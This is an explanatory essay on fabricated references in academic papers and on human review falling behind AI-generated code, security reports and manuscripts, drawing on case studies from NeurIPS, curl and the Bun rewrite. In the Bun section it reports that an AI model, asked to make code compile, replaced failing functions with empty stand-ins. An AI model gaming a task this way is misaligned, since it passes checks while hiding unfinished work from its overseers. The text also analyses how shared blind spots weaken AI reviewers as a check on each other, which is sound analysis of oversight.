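At least three reviewers read each NeurIPS paper, and in 2025 the conference told them to flag hallucinations. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the conference's board as saying that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is a reasonable point about the science, and it also helps explain why reviewers don't check references. They judge whether the method works and the result is new, and a fake reference in the introduction usually affects neither.

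The effort is also large compared with the chance of finding anything. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' data has 39 references. At the 2025 rate of 2.59%, about one paper in 39 is affected, so a reviewer would have to look up

39 × 39 = 1,521 references

to find one affected paper on average. At a minute each, that takes about 25 hours. The reviewer is unpaid and has a deadline, and nobody blames a reviewer individually for missing a fake. In the cost-benefit model, L is close to zero for the person making the check, even if the error matters to other people.

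A specialist may spot a fake citation without looking it up. Sakai and colleagues think that only readers who know the cited work well are likely to notice a fake, and conferences often assign reviewers to papers outside their specialty. The fakes also tend to combine real names with believable titles. Naddaf and Quill show an invented article on short mental health treatments, credited to researchers who had all published together on similar subjects and placed in a plausible volume of a real journal.

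Authors are in a better position to check because they are supposed to have read what they cite. Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates of hallucinated references in papers by larger teams. This may be because more people had a chance to notice the errors, but small teams may also rely on AI more. Authors who cited non-existent work had also published less before 2023 than comparable authors, so they may have known the literature less well.

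Even an author who checks a citation can be misled. Sakai and colleagues found an invented paper about attacks on language models that had its own entry in Google Scholar, where most researchers would look it up. Google Scholar creates such entries from the reference lists of other papers, so a fake paper cited in one article can look real to the next author who searches for it. Zhao and colleagues found that these entries have become much more common since 2024. To be sure a paper exists, an author has to open it or find it on the publisher's site.

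In one case described by Naddaf and Quill, the authors said they had checked their references. Guillaume Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, got a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The reference gave a title similar to one of his preprints, but named the wrong journal and had a broken identifier. One of the paper's authors said the team had verified all the references that ChatGPT suggested, and that a corrupted one was introduced during drafting. If so, the team needed to check the final list as well as each reference when they first found it.

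### Rules and automated checks before publication

Conferences and publishers increasingly treat a fake reference as a reason to reject a paper, but their rules differ:

- **NeurIPS and ICLR:** Both treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection, and NeurIPS can also revoke an acceptance, according to Shmatko and colleagues. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, also works with GPTZero to screen submissions.
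- **Springer Nature:** It withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references.
- **Sage and Taylor & Francis:** They may reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct.
- **Wiley:** It may ask the author to clarify minor problems.
- **arXiv:** The preprint server has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder.

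The Review of International Political Economy is stricter than its publisher. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She doesn't let the authors resubmit. She uses plagiarism software to flag references that only partly match published ones, then checks those by hand.

Other publishers have automated the first step of checking references. Frontiers built its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, though some flagged problems turn out to be harmless. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool for all the journals it owns. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was still exploring its options.

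Automated screening greatly reduces the work of checking citations, but people still have to check many by hand. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and sent 9,000 for manual checks. At three minutes each, those would take 450 hours, compared with 35,000 hours for the full set. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. ICLR rejected the manuscripts in which it confirmed a hallucination but wouldn't say how many.

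A conference can reduce the manual work further by checking only papers with several flagged references, but it would then miss most of the papers that contain fakes. In Sakai and colleagues' data, 77 papers had at least four flagged references, and 59 of them (77%) contained a fake. But 236 of the 295 papers with fakes had fewer than four flagged references. A tool that rejected papers automatically would either make many false accusations or miss many fakes, so for now the flag is more useful as a reason for a person to check the paper.

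In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis considers such checks difficult and error-prone and would rather change how authors enter references. Requiring a working identifier for each source, as some of Retraction Watch's readers suggested, would have a similar effect and make checks much faster, because software could fetch the title and authors from the publisher's record and compare them. But the requirement would be harder to apply to older books and to sources in smaller journals. Authors can already check their own references with free tools such as CheckIfExist before they submit.

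There is some evidence that publishers stop many fabricated citations. Grounded AI's chief executive says its tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. His company sells the tool, and the two sets of papers may differ in other ways, but a large drop is plausible if editors reject weak papers for other reasons.

Zhao and colleagues report a worse result. They followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to publication, and 85.3% of the references they identified as hallucinated were still in the published version. This figure doesn't contradict the other one, because it covers only accepted papers and so leaves out any that journals rejected for their references. Together, the two findings suggest that journals filter out some bad manuscripts but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

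Moderators at arXiv have a similar effect, although they don't systematically check references. The rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times as high in the manuscripts they rejected as in those they accepted. But they accept far more manuscripts than they reject, so an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references were still in accepted manuscripts.

These tools, like a look-up in a case-law database, don't catch real sources that fail to support the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented references are the "tip of the iceberg".

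### Who finds the errors and who pays for them

How soon someone finds a fake reference depends a lot on how many people read the document and whether any of them know the subject.

| Case | Who found the errors | Time from publication | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte report | A researcher in the field | Seven weeks at most | About six weeks later |
| US health report | Reporters and the named authors | One week | Within hours |
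| Reading list | Readers | About two days | Within days |
| Ars Technica article | The man it misquoted | Two days at most | Retracted within two days |
| Biomedical papers | Topaz's audit | Up to three years | None for 98.4% at the time of the audit |

The first four cases are famous because someone caught them quickly, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical error lasts. Invented sources could stay for years in a consultant's report that few specialists read. The 98.4% figure, which Topaz gave to ThePrint, is skewed the other way because it includes papers that were only weeks old, and in many cases probably nobody had told the publisher about the errors. It shows that corrections are rare when no one complains, but not that publishers refuse to make them.

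Publishers also disagree with some of their critics about how to correct papers with fake references. In a commentary on the Lancet audit, two former editors of medical journals argued that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, which might make other authors check more carefully. Topaz thinks a correction is enough when one or two fake references are incidental to the findings. A retraction would penalize authors more heavily, but it would also remove sound results over a mistake in the introduction and harm co-authors who had nothing to do with the references.

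People who skip the check often lose little. Deloitte lost part of its fee, and the freelancer lost his work with the syndicate. Most researchers whose papers contain fabricated citations have so far lost nothing, and other people do the extra work. Doctors and guideline writers may search for evidence that doesn't exist, and researchers such as Crawford and Keyes have to explain that they never wrote the work cited. Topaz's team found that review articles, which doctors often read in place of the original studies, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than that of other papers.

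## When AI output grows faster than the time to review it

A person who would gladly check any single output may still not have time to check them all. Suppose a company has ten reviewers, each with two hours a day to read code changes, and a proper read takes 30 minutes. Together they have 20 hours, enough for 40 changes. If AI tools raise the number of changes to 80 a day, the reviewers have three options:

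- They can spend 15 minutes on each change.
- They can keep to 30 minutes and leave 40 changes waiting every day. After 20 working days the queue holds 800 changes, or another 20 days of work.
- They can let 40 changes a day through unread.

Which option is best depends on how fast reviewers find faults. Say that 4 of the 80 changes contain a serious fault and that a 30-minute read finds 60% of them. If the reviewers read a random half, they find on average

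4 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 1.2 faults a day

Reading all 80 changes in half the time is better only if a 15-minute read still finds more than 30% of the faults, and it may not. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes to work out what a change is for, halving the time leaves 5 minutes for finding faults instead of 20. Reviewers who can tell which changes are riskier find more faults in the same time. If the riskier half contains three of the four faults, they find 1.8 a day by reviewing that half.

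In the cost-benefit model, the cost of a check now includes the other change that the reviewer could have read instead.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that ran into this problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company put no cap on their use of AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

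| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

After ten months, developers were producing pull requests at 2.09 times their earlier rate. More developers were also active, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The pull requests were also longer, which raised the number of lines per reviewer to roughly 2.4 times the earlier level.

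The percentages understate how much more code went unreviewed. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful review in total, but the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

The company had something like all three outcomes in the example. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Queues grew too. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered only because more pull requests merged without a written human comment.

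Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed code less carefully because AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were about as likely as the author's other ones to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. So the decline in review probably came from the volume of output.

However, the study can't show how long anyone spent reading. Its measure of review time runs from the first human review to the merge, so it includes nights, meetings and waiting for the author to reply. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer by this measure, which could mean that reviewers read more slowly or just that more time passed between reads.

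### What flat revert rates show

Merge rates and revert rates (how often changes were later undone) stayed roughly flat while human review declined. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is fair, because if a large share of the unread changes had broken the product, engineers would have had to undo many of them. People who opened AI-written pull requests also weren't disproportionately busy with bug fixes in the two weeks after a merge.

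But a revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair the fault. A security hole can go unnoticed in a working program for years, and there are fewer people who could notice it when fewer read the code. Engineers can also repair a fault with a new pull request, and bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether the bug-fix pull requests repaired old faults or new ones.

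The number of faults can also grow while the fault rate stays flat. If 1% of changes contain a serious fault, 1,000 changes contain 10 and 3,100 contain 31.

Even if quality did hold up, the reason is unclear. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or people may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case the company lost little when people stopped reading. These explanations have very different implications for how much human review to keep, but the revert rate would be the same under both.

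### More code but few more releases

At He's company, merges kept pace with the code because the code got less review. Across GitHub, though, finished software has grown more slowly than code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and matched those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. With coding agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

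Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that more code is a poor replacement for more human work. For a single stage with equal weights (an assumption made here for illustration), output is

Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

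where A is the code coming in and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises Y by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26% unless people also put in more effort.

The study doesn't measure review directly, so review may be only part of the bottleneck. Developers may put more changes into each release, or write code that was never worth releasing. People's willingness to try new software may be another limit. The researchers found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

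### Maintainers who ran out of time

Maintainers of free software can't control how much other people send them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool used in phones, cars, televisions and many other programs and devices. During 2025 people sent the project large numbers of AI-written security reports, many describing functions and crashes that didn't exist. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg added a form that required people to declare any use of AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for security reports.

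The bad reports then mostly disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. One Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, the project accepted no security reports in July so that its maintainers could rest, and resumed on 3 August. In October, about 10 reports arrived every day for several days (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

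According to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist as soon as they look for the function. If the bug is real, they have to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. More accurate AI therefore doesn't necessarily reduce review work. Even at two hours each, ten reports would take up all 20 hours available to the ten reviewers in the opening example.

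Other projects have the same problem. The team behind OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption, said messages to its security inbox had risen from about 9 a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were using the same AI tools and reporting the same faults.

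The same may be happening to academic reviewers. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle, but he gives no data for this. His more useful point is that reviewers used to treat polished writing as a sign of careful work, and AI can now produce polished writing with little effort. Reviewers have therefore lost a quick way to decide which papers deserve their time, just as the number of papers may be about to grow.

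### Choosing what people read

One response is to focus human review on the riskiest items. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to post reports of low or medium severity publicly and send only serious ones privately. Over 90% of past submissions quickly turned out to be below high severity, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). The private queue should therefore shrink by about nine tenths. Someone still has to assess the public reports, but outsiders can now help. Attackers can read them too, so this makes sense only for minor faults.

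How well sorting by risk works depends on who assigns the ratings. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for reported 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email (Stenberg 2026, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of them low and one medium. Assessing all 45 would take 90 hours at two hours each. If maintainers read only the reports that an AI system rates as serious, they will miss any dangerous fault that it wrongly rates as low.

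People can find such errors by checking a random sample of the items they would otherwise skip. In the opening example, reviewers who let 40 changes a day through could still read 5 of them at random, or 100 in 20 working days. This would take an eighth of their time. If none of the 100 contained a serious fault, and a read reliably found such faults, the true rate would probably be below 3%, because at 3% the chance of drawing 100 clean changes is about 5%. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review and monitor what people no longer read. They didn't test whether this works.

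Whoever generates the output can also filter it before passing it on. In November 2026, Microsoft and GitHub ran an AI security system on six free software projects and found 9,791 potential problems, according to Centrum.cz. After removing duplicates, sorting the results automatically and having specialists check them, they sent the maintainers 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. Maintainers had fixed 55 by 15 November. The filtering left maintainers with much less to read, but Centrum.cz doesn't report how many of the discarded findings were real.

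### Smaller changes and limits on submissions

Reviewers often prefer small changes, but at the company He studied, the share of pull requests with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. However, splitting a 60-line change into two 30-line changes saves time only if long changes take disproportionately longer to understand, because reviewers still have to read the same 60 lines, plus a second description. The split would also count as twice the output at a company that measures output in pull requests, as this one did.

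Limits on submissions directly reduce the number to review. In October, curl lowered its limit to two open pull requests per contributor, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes their agents had written, and the limit gives them a reason to finish one properly before sending another. It can't do much when many different people each submit something, which is what happens with curl's security reports.

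If maintainers stop accepting reports entirely, the vulnerabilities they don't read about still endanger users, as Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop*. The July closure gave people a break, but it did not stop the October surge. The effect of ending the payments is also hard to judge, because bad reports became rare soon afterwards, but AI models were improving at the same time.

### Tests in place of reading

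Some changes are too large for anyone to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once on Bun's 535,496 lines of code, and after 11 days Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read it, or more than a year of full-time work.

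Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on some platforms. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the old and new versions. He merged the code only after confirming that the tests were running and that every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

Sumner also had to watch the process closely. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This met the literal request but would have left parts of Bun missing. He changed the AI reviewers' instructions so they would reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them.

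By July he knew of 19 things that the rewrite had broken, and his team had fixed them all. One bug involved a line of code that checked for an error and also did work the program needed. Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users get, so the needed work was removed too. The bug didn't appear in the version that developers use for debugging. The new code may have other faults that nobody has found, but it has had a serious trial, because Claude Code has used it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program.

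Bun is close to the ideal case for tests. The old version defined exactly what the new one should do, and a large test suite existed before the AI wrote the new code. With a new feature, someone first has to decide what correct behaviour is, and any tests that the AI writes may share its mistakes.

### Who checks the AI reviewers?

In the Bun rewrite, at least two other copies of Claude reviewed every piece of Claude's code, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. They saw the changed lines but not the reasoning behind them. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were catching differences between the old and new code, and read a lot of the code himself. That is probably more supervision than many AI reviewers get, but he doesn't report what share of faults they missed. At He's company, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, and He and colleagues note that researchers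 are only beginning to evaluate such tools.

A fresh copy of a model is not biased by having planned the work, but it has the same gaps in knowledge as the copy that wrote it. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 4%. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses, or 10% of all faults, are ones that no copy of the model can detect. Even if the other misses are independent, two reviewers together miss about 11%, and a hundred still miss 10%.

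One regression in Bun shows how a fault can survive this kind of review. The original code set the size of a memory block to 2,048 entries. Claude set it to 64, with a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase. This cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the new limit. Either the reviewers accepted the number as temporary or nobody came back to it.

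Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers resemble one another more than people do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people and 5.1% for an AI and a person. These figures measure overlap in what reviewers said, so they are only indirect evidence that AI reviewers miss the same things. The duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about also suggest that AI reviewers are alike, since people who run the same tools find the same faults.

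AI reviewers can still add a lot to human ones. In the same study, 81.8% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were correct. But a second AI reviewer probably adds less than the first, and replacing all the human reviewers loses criticisms that only they would have made. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of participants in a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference. 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought they overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

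### What a required reviewer is worth

Companies often answer worries about AI agents by promising that a person will approve what the agents do. That promise is hard to judge without knowing how many actions the person must approve and how much time they have. If one person has an hour a day to approve 1,000 actions, each gets 3.6 seconds. At He's company, about half of all pull requests had a human approval and no human comment. Some of those approvals surely followed a careful read, but the approval record can't be used to tell which ones.

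Time per item is easier to measure, if a company records how long the change was open on the reviewer's screen and not how long it sat in a queue. A long time is weak evidence that the review worked, because a reviewer can stare at a change for half an hour and miss the fault. A very short time is more informative, because nobody can evaluate 300 lines in 20 seconds.

To measure the detection rate, a company has to plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic did this when it showed testers a dangerous command, which 13.6% rejected. The planted faults should resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure none reach the product. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so a small team would have to combine several months of results. Reviewers who know some faults are planted may also read more carefully. The result would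 then overestimate the rate for teams that don't plant faults, but the extra care is a good reason to keep planting them.
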